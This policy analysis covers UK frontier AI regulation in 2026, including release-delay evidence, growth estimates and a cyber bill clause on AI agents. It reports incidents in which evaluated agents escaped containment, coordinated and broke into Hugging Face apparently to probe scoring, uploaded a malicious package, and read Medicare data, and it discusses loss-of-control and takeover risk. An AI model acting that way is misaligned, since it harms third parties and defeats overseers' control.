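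Regulators generally cannot suspend a law because a company asks them to, so the full scheme needs an Act. In March 2026 a minister told the Lords that legislation was coming (Westminster Brief). The King's Speech in May included a Regulating for Growth Bill with sandbox powers that would apply across the economy (Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026*, 2026). In July Peter Kyle, by then business secretary, promoted the bill at a company that builds uncrewed ships, which must follow laws written before such ships existed (Department for Business & Trade's *UK to become world’s fastest market to commercialise innovation with regulatory shake-up*).

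In June, ministers launched a weaker version, which needed no Act and can explain rules to companies but not relax them. Four regulators advise companies developing AI for legal services, but joining brings no regulatory approval and legal requirements "will remain the same", according to the Ministry of Justice's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*. Applications were open until 27 September (SRA's *Applications open for government's Advisory AI Growth Lab in legal services* (2026)), and ministers planned to extend the scheme to other sectors later in the year (Legal Futures' *Legal services lead way as government's first AI Growth Lab*).

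The Growth Lab and a frontier law would hardly conflict. A conveyancing firm that wants an AI system to check property documents needs to know what its own regulator will accept, but it does not need the underlying model's developer to be free of safety duties. Ministers could therefore relax rules for the firm while tightening them for the developer. The firm might even find it easier to persuade its regulator if the model came with reliable test results.

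### How often companies have released models late

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), provides the best evidence on late launches. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared availability in the EU and the UK with availability in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each difference. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

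The dataset contains 68 delays and non-releases. The researchers seem to have counted a model twice if it was late in both places, since 11% of 375 (about 41) plus 7% (about 26) is close to 68. They tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power or weak support for a language. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Images, audio and live video caused more difficulty than text.

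The UK had no frontier AI statute during those eight years, so the 7% cannot measure the effect of one. It does show that companies sometimes keep a product out of Britain because of its laws. The difference between the two percentages is more useful for drafting a bill. Britain and the EU have broadly the same data protection rules, and the researchers think the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models. A British frontier AI law with clear guidance from the first day would probably delay fewer launches than a vaguer law with the same duties.

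The EU's AI Act would be a closer comparison, but it is too new to judge. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any release. However, its duties on general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

The percentages also give a minor model the same weight as a company's best. Britain never had to wait for the top model on the capability index the researchers used. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then ranked first, although software developers there could build on it immediately. Meta held back the largest share of its releases, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. Delays have become rarer, and no publicly released model was delayed in the first five months of 2026.

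Companies also offered several models only to selected organisations that year, and American export controls made Anthropic withdraw two. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a bigger barrier to European access than European regulation is. MPs have drawn a similar lesson about relying on allies for important technology, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*. A permissive British law would do little to remove American restrictions.

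Markeviciute (2026) overstated GovAI's findings in the article *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, which opened by saying that the rules were stalling AI adoption. GovAI counted releases, not use. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told her that policymakers should consider delayed access when they design AI rules. This advice is sensible and compatible with binding rules.

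### What other governments already require

A British law would apply to companies that already have legal duties elsewhere. The table lists the main duties on developers of the most powerful models. The American columns list the duties on large frontier developers.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
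| Safety policy | Manage severe risks; the Code of Practice adds a written framework, which goes to the Commission | Publish a framework, follow it and review it every year | Similar to California |
| New models | Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks found | Publish a report summarising the risk assessment and any part outsiders played in it | Similar to California |
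| Incidents | Report serious ones without undue delay; the Code sets first deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's SB 315 also places transparency and safety obligations on frontier developers.

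The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with compulsory duties under the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both must still obey the Act. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Code requires less of developers after an open-weight release, because they can hardly monitor copies on other people's machines. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that the Code concentrates instead on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to businesses that use the model.

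The penalties in the EU and California differ far more than the duties. A company with a worldwide turnover of $40 billion could face a fine of $1.2 billion in the EU, but $1 million for a violation in California. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. California's law mainly requires companies to tell the public and the state what they are doing.

### What a matching British law would add

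A British duty to publish a safety framework would place almost no extra burden on these companies, since they already publish one for California. It would also add little protection, because people in Britain can already read that framework. Its main value would be that it would still apply if Congress overrode the state laws, as OpenAI has proposed. A British court could also penalise a company for misleading British readers.

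A British requirement to report incidents would add more, because the existing laws send reports to EU and US state authorities and give the British government no right to see them. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California and copies records from a British council's computers. Under California's law, a loss of control normally counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so the developer might not have to tell anyone. A British law could define incidents more widely and require developers to report them to someone who could warn other councils. Companies already have staff who write such reports, so the additional cost would be small if Britain accepted the same form and a similar deadline.

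Suppose ten developers each hired 20 more people to comply with British rules, at £250,000 a year per person including overheads. The total cost would be £50 million a year, which is less than AISI's current budget. Even a cost several times higher would matter little to companies that spend billions on training.

Compulsory testing and a power to block releases would add the most protection but also create the greatest risk of delay. No British body can currently require testing or block a release, and foreign regulators with such powers have no duty to use them on Britain's behalf. Much of the delay could be avoided if AISI tested models during the developer's own final checks, as it did with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. If the testers found a serious problem, the release would be delayed, as the law intends.

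Small differences in format can still waste effort. The EU, for example, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Maynard, who collected these summaries for a personal blog, found that there was no central register and that almost every company had produced a different kind of document. If a British regulator accepted foreign documents and collected them in one place, they would be more useful, and developers would not have to write anything new.

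### The £400 billion estimate

Supporters and opponents of regulation both often quote large estimates of how much AI could add to growth. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its case for new safeguards by saying that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The figure comes from research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which estimated that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to annual growth in British labour productivity, the amount each worker produces.

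The committee based its sum on current GDP, and it is easy to reconstruct. Its yearly figure of £38 billion is 1.3% of an economy of about £2.9 trillion. If that extra growth compounds for ten years, the gain is:

**£2.9 trillion × (1.013^10 − 1) ≈ £400 billion**

The same calculation gives about £120 billion at the bottom of the OECD's range, so £400 billion is the optimistic end of a wide range. Reaching it would also require higher productivity to turn fully into higher output, which will not happen if AI leaves many people without work.

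Ministers have drawn a much smaller figure from the same research. In June 2026 Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, said the same 0.4 to 1.3 points could mean up to £140 billion of additional output by 2035 (Reeves, in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*). Solicitors Journal's *Call for evidence on AI regulation* gives £140 billion as the top of a range for 2030. Eighteen months before Reeves's speech, ministers had preferred an International Monetary Fund estimate of gains averaging up to £47 billion a year over a decade. An industry taskforce backed by executives from Microsoft and Cisco put the gain at £75 billion by 2035, according to ITPro's *A big tech taskforce has unveiled a blueprint for UK AI leadership*.

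In November 2026, the British Chambers of Commerce (BCC) published the most optimistic forecast of how AI adoption could affect UK GDP. It projects that GDP will be about 2% higher by the end of 2031 in a moderate scenario and more than 10% higher in an ambitious one. The ambitious scenario assumes that AI makes workers 57% more productive at 12% of their tasks (ABC Money, *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%*, 2026). Multiplying those figures gives a direct gain of about 7%, so the rest must come from other effects in the model, such as extra investment. Both scenarios are based on research by Anthropic, which sells AI to businesses.

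These figures can put a rough upper limit on the cost of delay, though none of them measures the effect of a rule on frontier developers. If a British law set the whole country's progress with AI back by a month, annual output would be lower by a twelfth of a year's gain for as long as the country stayed a month behind. That is about £3 billion a year on the committee's optimistic figure and about £1 billion at the bottom of the OECD range.

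That would be a large loss from paperwork, but the assumption behind it is extreme. A month's wait for a new model doesn't stop anyone from using the old one, and most businesses use far less than the full capabilities of the models they can already buy. In a 2026 government survey, only 32% of businesses used any AI technology, and 14% considered AI tools highly or critically important to their work. Companies that use the newest models to write software or find security flaws would lose more from waiting.

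### Whether rules raise trust, and trust raises adoption

The committee argues that AI will bring its full benefits only if people trust it, and that safeguards would therefore help growth. According to SCL, it thinks effective protections would give small businesses in particular the confidence to adopt AI. This argument holds only if rules on developers increase people's trust in AI and that trust leads them to use it more.

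There is decent evidence that people want rules for AI. In late 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents, and 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. The survey measured how people expect to feel, which is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour after a law has passed.

The Tony Blair Institute and Ipsos surveyed 3,727 UK adults in 2025. Of these, 39% saw AI as a threat to the economy and 20% as an opportunity, and more than half had not used it in the past year. Distrust of AI's outputs was the main obstacle to adoption for 38%. The margin of sampling error for these figures is less than two percentage points. People who use AI regularly trust it more, but the poll data don't establish which comes first. Some people probably come to trust AI by using it.

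A frontier law would also do little to reduce distrust of AI outputs. If someone stops using a chatbot because it invented a court case, AISI's tests of whether it can help with biological weapons will not bring them back. Businesses that sell AI products and the regulators of each sector are mostly responsible for accuracy in ordinary work.

The growth in businesses' use of AI since then also counts against a simple version of the committee's argument. The share using AI doubled from 16% to 32% between the government's 2025 and 2026 surveys, while Britain had no law on frontier AI. When asked about obstacles, 67% of businesses that had adopted AI and 78% of those planning to mentioned limited skills or knowledge. Training would probably help most of them more than a new regulator would.

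Uncertainty about rules does lead some large companies to delay AI projects. Harris Poll, in a survey for the software company Dataiku, asked 500 chief executives in Britain, France, Germany and the United States whether unclear or changing regulation had made them do so. In Britain 26% said yes, against 59% in France (Digitalisation World's *UK CEOs push ahead with AI as European rivals struggle with regulation*). An even split would mean only about 125 people per country, but a gap of 33 points is too big to be chance. Dataiku sells AI software, and French executives may have been thinking of the whole AI Act, which regulates many users of AI as well as developers. Still, the poll is a reason to avoid adding broad duties for operators, and to avoid announcing a law and then leaving its contents open for years, as Britain did with frontier AI.

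The committee's argument about accidents is stronger. It says recent incidents involving AI agents have damaged trust. A law on frontier AI that prevented one notorious disaster could protect adoption, though no survey of present attitudes would detect this. Nobody can reliably estimate that benefit, but it does not depend on the public reading safety reports.

### The case against a national rule

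British business groups do not all oppose regulation. The British Chambers of Commerce wants more help for businesses to adopt AI, backed by a regulatory framework covering safety and security. The Confederation of British Industry says trust and good governance help companies to use AI widely, but it proposes a voluntary scheme for responsible AI (CBI's *UK must accelerate trusted AI adoption to drive growth*). Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Infosecurity Magazine in October 2026 that "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness" would not make the country more resilient. She also praised the government's attention to incident reporting.

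Sceptics' more serious objection, beyond the cost of compliance, is that binding rules could delay Britain's access to foreign models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, points out that Britain has no general-purpose model developer and depends on American and Chinese models. Cyber defenders need the best models quickly because attackers will use them too. She gives the example of OpenAI's tools being used that month to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts think about 70% of websites use. A law that delayed such tools would leave Britain more exposed to attacks, perhaps for little extra safety, since the EU and American states already regulate the same companies.

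Smith supports her case with GovAI's figure of 7%, which she attributes to "regulatory friction". The figure comes mostly from data protection cases and does not cover security tests, though her general point about dependence holds without it. A law could also reduce the danger she describes by letting vetted defenders, such as the National Cyber Security Centre and the security teams of hospitals and banks, use a model while AISI was still testing it. This arrangement would be familiar to developers, who have already released their strongest cyber models to selected organisations first.

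Other replies to the sceptics are less convincing. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, an article calling for an AI law across the economy, calls the choice between innovation and regulation a false dichotomy. It cites Britain's sandbox for financial technology, which nearly a hundred jurisdictions have copied. The sandbox shows that a flexible regulator can help new companies, but it is not evidence about compulsory tests for developers, because its purpose was to make existing rules easier to satisfy. An MP who used to work for Ofcom argued in the Commons that leaving the internet unregulated to help innovation had let a few large companies take it over (Westminster Brief). A few large companies did take over, but large companies also dominate many regulated industries.

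### British start-ups

A law limited to frontier developers would exempt almost every British start-up, because hardly any of them train frontier models. A 30-person company that sells a legal assistant built on an American developer's model, for example, would have no obligations under it. The company might pay slightly more for the model, but £50 million of compliance costs, shared among ten developers and all their customers worldwide, would barely change the price.

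The law could even help the start-up sell its product. Before buying, a hospital or a bank will ask whether the underlying model is safe, and a small firm that did not train the model cannot find out. The EU requires developers to tell businesses that build on their models what the models can and cannot do. A similar British duty would let the start-up give customers a tested answer instead of a promise it cannot check.

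A British start-up would suffer mainly if a developer launched a better model late in Britain and the start-up's American competitors got it first. The law would then affect the start-up despite placing no duties on it. This is another reason to give testers a fixed deadline, and to let a launch go ahead if they haven't found a serious danger by then.

Binding rules could be awkward for a government that also wants British companies to build frontier models. Ministers have given their Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million to support such companies, and by June 2026 it had made three equity investments and supported six companies with computing power. If one of these companies reached the frontier, it would owe the same duties as OpenAI while earning far less. Established developers might not mind this, which is why the Lords committee that studied language models in 2024 worried about large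 firms shaping the rules. Parliament could excuse a small newcomer from some reporting, but it could not sensibly excuse it from testing, because a model's danger does not depend on the size of the company that built it.

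## January to mid-October 2026: AI agent incidents and pressure to legislate

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 announced 35 bills, by DLA Piper's count in *Westminster Watch* (2026), but no AI bill. Lewis Silkin (2026) called substantive legislation on AI "conspicuous in its absence". AI was only a minor part of other bills. The Police Reform Bill would set legal rules for police use of facial recognition, according to DLA Piper (2026), and the Regulating for Growth Bill would let businesses test new products, including AI, under relaxed rules. Neither would impose safety duties on companies for training frontier models. Figueiredo reported in *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (2026) that industry groups liked the testing powers but complained that businesses still lacked clarity.

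Ministers had given little reason to expect anything else. In January an MP asked for the timetable of an AI bill, and Narayan replied that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions". In April another MP asked about compulsory safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan answered that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. That does not really answer the question, because systems still in development are not yet in use.

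A week after the King's Speech, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's work had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. The minister had just pointed to the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets the government apply rules on illegal content to chatbots previously not covered by them. Those rules apply to what a chatbot produces once the public is using it, but Dodds was asking about checks before release, which were still voluntary. Westminster Brief reproduces the exchange.

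### The change of government

Prime Minister Keir Starmer was already in trouble when the King read the speech, because Labour had done badly in that month's elections. Andy Burnham replaced him in July and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on 22 July. On 16 July, a minister who was asked in the Lords about AI legislation cited the Regulating for Growth Bill and the work of AISI, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief.

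Kanishka Narayan gained most from the change. When he gave evidence on human rights and AI in February, he was Minister for AI Opportunities and a parliamentary under-secretary, the lowest rank of minister (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026)). By 4 September he was Minister for AI "attending Cabinet", which meant he took part in its meetings without being a full member (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Burnham told MPs that the promotion had "lifted the level of the conversation about artificial intelligence" (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). But there was no longer a technology secretary, and Narayan had no department of his own to prepare a bill.

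### The agent incidents

The pressure for a law grew over the summer because AI agents had attacked real organisations without anyone telling them to.

In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was running through a cyber-security evaluation in July escaped its limits and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ITPro reports that they reached its live production database. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

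This case matters most for rules on testing, because the usual remedy for dangerous models is more testing before release, and here the test itself created the danger. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly gain unauthorised access to a computer, but a developer whose agents break in against its wishes has probably not committed that offence.

Anthropic's disclosures are more relevant to containment. On 30 July the company said that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had misconfigured, Anadolu Agency reported. The first incident was in April. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and the package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Misconfiguring a test is an ordinary mistake. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses guard against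 such mistakes with fixed standards and inspections, but British law sets no such standards for AI developers.

In Australia, the main problem was disclosure. An OpenAI agent got into a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read information it had no permission to see. The Australian government said it knew of no access to personal medical records and had no evidence of a wider breach. Neal Swaelens of Manifold Security told Infosecurity Magazine that the intrusion took months to detect and disclose. He concluded that a reporting duty would achieve little unless developers also monitored their agents as they ran to detect such incidents.

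The Hugging Face case supports him. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A legal duty on OpenAI to report within 24 hours of discovery would have produced no report during those four days. The Medicare intrusion would probably have fallen outside California's reporting duty as well, because it physically harmed nobody.

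In AISI's own tests in late July, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of 122 runs. The count doesn't show how serious the actions were, and they should not be equated with the Hugging Face attack. But they do weaken the assumption that dangerous tests are safe when a government institute runs them. If Parliament required developers to hand over models with their safeguards off, AISI would run more of the riskiest tests, so any containment standards should apply to it as well.

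### The September update

The science committee wrote to Narayan on 4 September asking for an update on several matters, beginning with the OpenAI agents. Three days later the government published a general update on AI, which did not list a frontier AI bill.

Ministers slightly changed what they said about existing law. According to Business Quarter, a government spokesperson said people "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" as AI becomes more capable. Any new measures would be based on evidence and address identified risks.

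This was a step back from Labour's earlier position, although many people read it as a step towards legislation. In January 2025 ministers had told MPs that specific AI legislation was necessary. Twenty months later, after agents from at least two developers had broken into other organisations, they would say only that it might become necessary. They promised to act on evidence but did not say what evidence they were waiting for. Ministers could fairly have replied that the incidents took place in American companies' tests, which a British law might not have covered, but nothing in the update suggested that they had drafted such a law and found it inadequate.

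### The human rights committee's report

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses and several parties, asked for far more than Labour had promised. It had started work in July 2025, a year before the attack on Hugging Face, and most of its inquiry concerned everyday uses of AI. It took more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral sessions, according to its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Witnesses described software that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flagged workers for discipline without good reason.

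The committee's main complaint was that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often weaker and less able to spot a fault. Conservative ministers had described the same gap in 2024 with their invented job applicant, Ms Smith, but the committee had real cases.

Regulators were less convinced that they needed a new law. The ICO told the committee that the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation" (Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026)). At a hearing in February, regulators asked for more money and closer cooperation, and warned that statutory powers alone would not deal with the ethical harms (Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026)). At least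 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, and although they know this work well, they also have an interest in not losing it to a new body.

The committee recommended an AI Bill covering every sector, with heavier duties for riskier systems. According to Mondaq, its main proposals were to:

- ban some uses outright, such as subliminal techniques, after a public consultation on the details;
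- require approval before anyone supplies or uses a system that poses a high risk to human rights;
- make everyone in the supply chain, from designer to user, check for risks in proportion to their role;
- tell people when AI significantly affects them;
- create a single independent regulator that could test systems, order them off the market and penalise companies;
- put AISI on a statutory footing and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to it.

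Under this scheme, Ms Smith would learn that software had helped to reject her. She could complain to one body, which could order a remedy without the expense of a court case. The overseas developer would have had its own duties from the start.

The last proposal on the list matters most for frontier AI. It does not depend on the others, since Parliament could require developers to submit models to AISI without regulating recruitment software. The committee did not explain clearly how AISI's testing would fit with the new regulator's own evaluations, so developers might have had to send the same model to two public bodies.

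The committee also recommended that the law prohibit the development of very powerful systems, such as AGI and superintelligence, that might be able to escape effective human control. This was much more radical than its other recommendations, and the committee left it out of its press summary. Several leading companies say they are trying to build AGI, so a ban would outlaw their central aim, at least in Britain. Parliament would have to define the ban clearly enough for a company to know when to stop.

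Most of the criticism was about the single regulator. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, called the idea ambitious and doubted that one body could know enough about fields as different as healthcare and legal services. In June the Conservative peer Lord Harper had opposed a single regulator in a Lords debate and defended the last government's approach (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). Sophie Sheldon of the law firm Simmons & Simmons took no side but thought pressure for "a single legislative answer" was growing, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

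In the first official reaction, a spokesperson praised AISI as the best-resourced security institute in the world (MyJoyOnline, *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*). In the full reply, due by 14 November, ministers did not commit to a bill, a new regulator or a statutory AISI, and said they would keep the framework under review (Society for Computers & Law, *This week's Tech-law round-up*, 2026). Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, accused the government of lacking urgency. He said that waiting to see what happens in such a fast-moving industry means noticing the risks late (TRT Haber, *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*).

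### The campaign against superintelligence

Others besides the human rights committee wanted a ban. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding regulation, and in 2026 a backbencher's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill came before Parliament. Labour's manifesto had promised duties for existing companies, but the campaigners are mainly concerned with superintelligent systems, which nobody has yet built, and many of them want the law to prohibit building them.

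In September, warnings from inside the industry added to the pressure to legislate. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies had failed to act responsibly and that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Then Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm that could take over the entire internet. He asked for slower development, but not a ban.

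These are the opinions of people who know the technology well, but nobody can check a figure like Hubinger's against past cases. The summer's incidents are better evidence for a narrower claim, that developers can lose control of agents much less capable than superintelligence. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, also points out that legislators have harm to deal with now, such as a false intelligence report that could have led to fighting. A law on testing and incidents would help with some present and future dangers, while a law aimed only at superintelligence would do little about the present ones.

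### Whether British law already bans it

At the Labour conference that autumn, Narayan responded to the campaigners by saying that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, so he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" with the transformer design, which nearly all chatbots use.

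The lawyers who replied disagreed with the second reason. Breese reports that John Buyers, a partner at CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Developers may lawfully train on material they own or have licensed, but in practice the cost and difficulty of licensing enough of it stop them. Owners can bring a civil claim against a developer that trains without permission, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime.

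Narayan was right that British law is restrictive. In March 2026 the government decided against a broad exception for AI training, so a company that copies protected works in Britain to train a commercial model still needs a licence, as Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) explains. A court can also order an infringer to stop, which could halt a training run. But someone has to sue first, and copyright owners usually want to be paid. Once they have been paid, copyright law does not limit what the model can do, even if it is a superintelligence.

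An even bigger gap is that ministers, in the same decision, declined to extend copyright rules to models that developers train abroad and supply in Britain. Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing pointed to Getty Images v Stability AI as the closest British courts have come to the subject. Getty, a picture agency, said Stability had copied its photographs to train an image generator. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain and dropped that part of the claim. A developer can therefore train a model in California, where most developers are based, and sell it in Britain.

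The government is trying to ease the current shortage of power and data centres, partly through the AI Growth Zones. In June a minister told the Lords that the government was putting £1.6 billion into Britain's own AI capability, most of it through a plan for hardware (Westminster Brief). If Narayan had been right about the law, the government would have been spending some of that money on helping companies work towards something they could not legally do.

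His practical point still holds, since nobody seems likely to build superintelligence in Britain soon and a British ban would not bind a laboratory in San Francisco. Campaigners have to say what their law would add, and the best answers are probably that it would cover Google DeepMind's work in London and give other countries something to copy. But the campaigners had asked whether the law forbids building superintelligence, and his point does not answer that.

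### Narayan's speech of 12 October

Burnham promised at the same conference that Britain would put AI "centre stage" during its 2027 G20 presidency and work towards a global code. Narayan set out domestic policy on 12 October, in his first speech since his promotion. He spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of superintelligence", according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, but he thought no new law was needed against it. Citing the Medicare case, he said a breach of Britain's own cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable".

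News reports mixed what the government had decided with what it was thinking about. The table separates them.

| Subject | Decided | Only under consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Government computer systems | Three ministers will lead the use of frontier AI to find weaknesses before attackers do | |
| National cyber defence | Dan Jarvis, the security minister, will lead a programme across government, and a National Cyber Action Plan will follow "soon" | |
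| Incidents involving AI agents | The National Cyber Security Centre, AISI and the culture and digital department will work out how to respond to them and contain them | How to identify and report near misses |
| Hospitals, utilities and other essential services | | Strengthening parts of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |
| Frontier developers | | Stronger legal protections, with no details |

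The firm commitments all concern the state's own defences. Two pilots had already found and helped to fix more than a thousand weaknesses in government systems, and a central monitoring service had cut the time to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight. Narayan also confirmed that AISI had resumed testing the newest models after the September interruption.

The government's wording on legislation was softer than some of the coverage suggested. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that there would be amendments to the cyber bill, while Tech.eu reported that the government was "exploring" them. The Cabinet Office said it "will examine" how to identify and report near misses (Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*), and WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that ministers were "examining stronger legal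 protections". Narayan did say that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He also asked developers to investigate unexpected behaviour and told them that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but companies would face no penalty for ignoring him.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that ministers were saying only that they would consider, explore and look at things, and that the speech contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Journalists asked Narayan whether British safeguards were futile while the United States wanted companies to regulate themselves, and he replied that Britain would go further than its allies where public safety required it. Polo's description was accurate on the day of the speech, but before the end of the month ministers had proposed new powers over AI agents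 in the cyber bill.

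## October and November 2026: powers over AI agents in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

On 19 October 2026, a week after Narayan's speech, the government tabled a new clause on AI agents for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had been in Parliament for almost a year. The clause would let ministers make regulations for investigating cyber incidents in which an agent may have got out of control. Ministers presented it as protection for essential services, while critics saw it as a power over AI companies anywhere in the world. Neither side can yet prove the other wrong, because the clause leaves so much to later regulations.

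### The Bill and the regulations it amends

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mainly amends the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, the UK's only cyber-security rules that apply across several sectors. Organisations covered by the regulations must take proportionate steps to secure the computer systems their services rely on and report serious incidents. Each sector has its own regulator, and some regulators differ between the four nations of the UK. The table lists the main ones and draws partly on Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026).

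| Service | Status | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and gas | Already covered | The energy department and Ofgem, the energy regulator |
| Healthcare | Already covered | The health department, in England |
| Drinking water | Already covered | The Drinking Water Inspectorate, in England |
| Transport | Already covered | The transport department, with the Civil Aviation Authority for aviation |
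| Digital infrastructure, such as the system that finds websites by name | Already covered | Ofcom |
| Online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing | Already covered | The ICO, which is becoming the Information Commission |
| Data centres of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 if they serve only their owner | Added by the Bill | Ofcom |
| Companies that remotely control at least 300 megawatts of demand from consumer appliances | Added by the Bill | The energy department and Ofgem |
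| Medium and large managed service providers, which run or support other organisations' IT | Added by the Bill | The ICO |

The additions reflect how much damage one company's systems can now do. For example, 300 megawatts is about 43,000 home car chargers running at 7 kilowatts each. A company that switched them all on or off at once, by mistake or because it was hacked, could disturb the electricity grid. A minister told the Lords in July that managed service providers have "deep access into their customers' systems", according to Westminster Brief.

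Regulators would also be able to designate a company as a "critical supplier" if its failure could seriously disrupt a regulated service. Part 3 of the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would let ministers "specify activities to be regulated", so the list of services could grow without another Act.

The Bill would require organisations to give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. As introduced, it would also raise the maximum fine for the worst breaches from £17 million to 4% of worldwide turnover, if that is higher. For an electricity company with a turnover of £2 billion, the maximum would be £80 million.

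All of this concerns the security of computer systems, whatever software runs on them. A water company that gives an AI agent control of its pumps already has to manage the risk, as it would with any other program. But the regulations contain no instructions specific to agents, and they give the company's regulator no clear way to question the people who trained the model.

### How the clause got into the Bill

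When ministers introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025, it contained no clause on AI agents. MPs finished their detailed work on it on 16 June 2026. On 14 July, peers complained that the Bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems two days later, so the disclosure did not prompt their complaint.

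The attack strengthened their case. By late August, peers had tabled amendments on AI for the Bill's committee stage. The government had to answer them during a reorganisation in which the science department that had written the Bill ceased to exist and the culture and digital department took over the Bill. Ministers added 64 amendments of their own, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Lord Holmes, who proposed 48 more, said the government's amendments would set up a separate regime for high-risk vendors and could force companies to get Cabinet Office clearance before signing some technology contracts.

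In his written statement of 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) promised only to "consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill can better protect essential services". The new clause followed on 19 October. Peers debated it at report stage on 26 October and completed the Bill's third reading on 2 November. The Bill then went back to the Commons, where MPs debated it later that month.

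### What the clause says

The proposed regulations would cover cases where a network or information system has been compromised and the cause may be "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. The word "may" means that ministers would not have to prove loss of control before starting an investigation, since investigators often won't know the cause until they have examined the agent.

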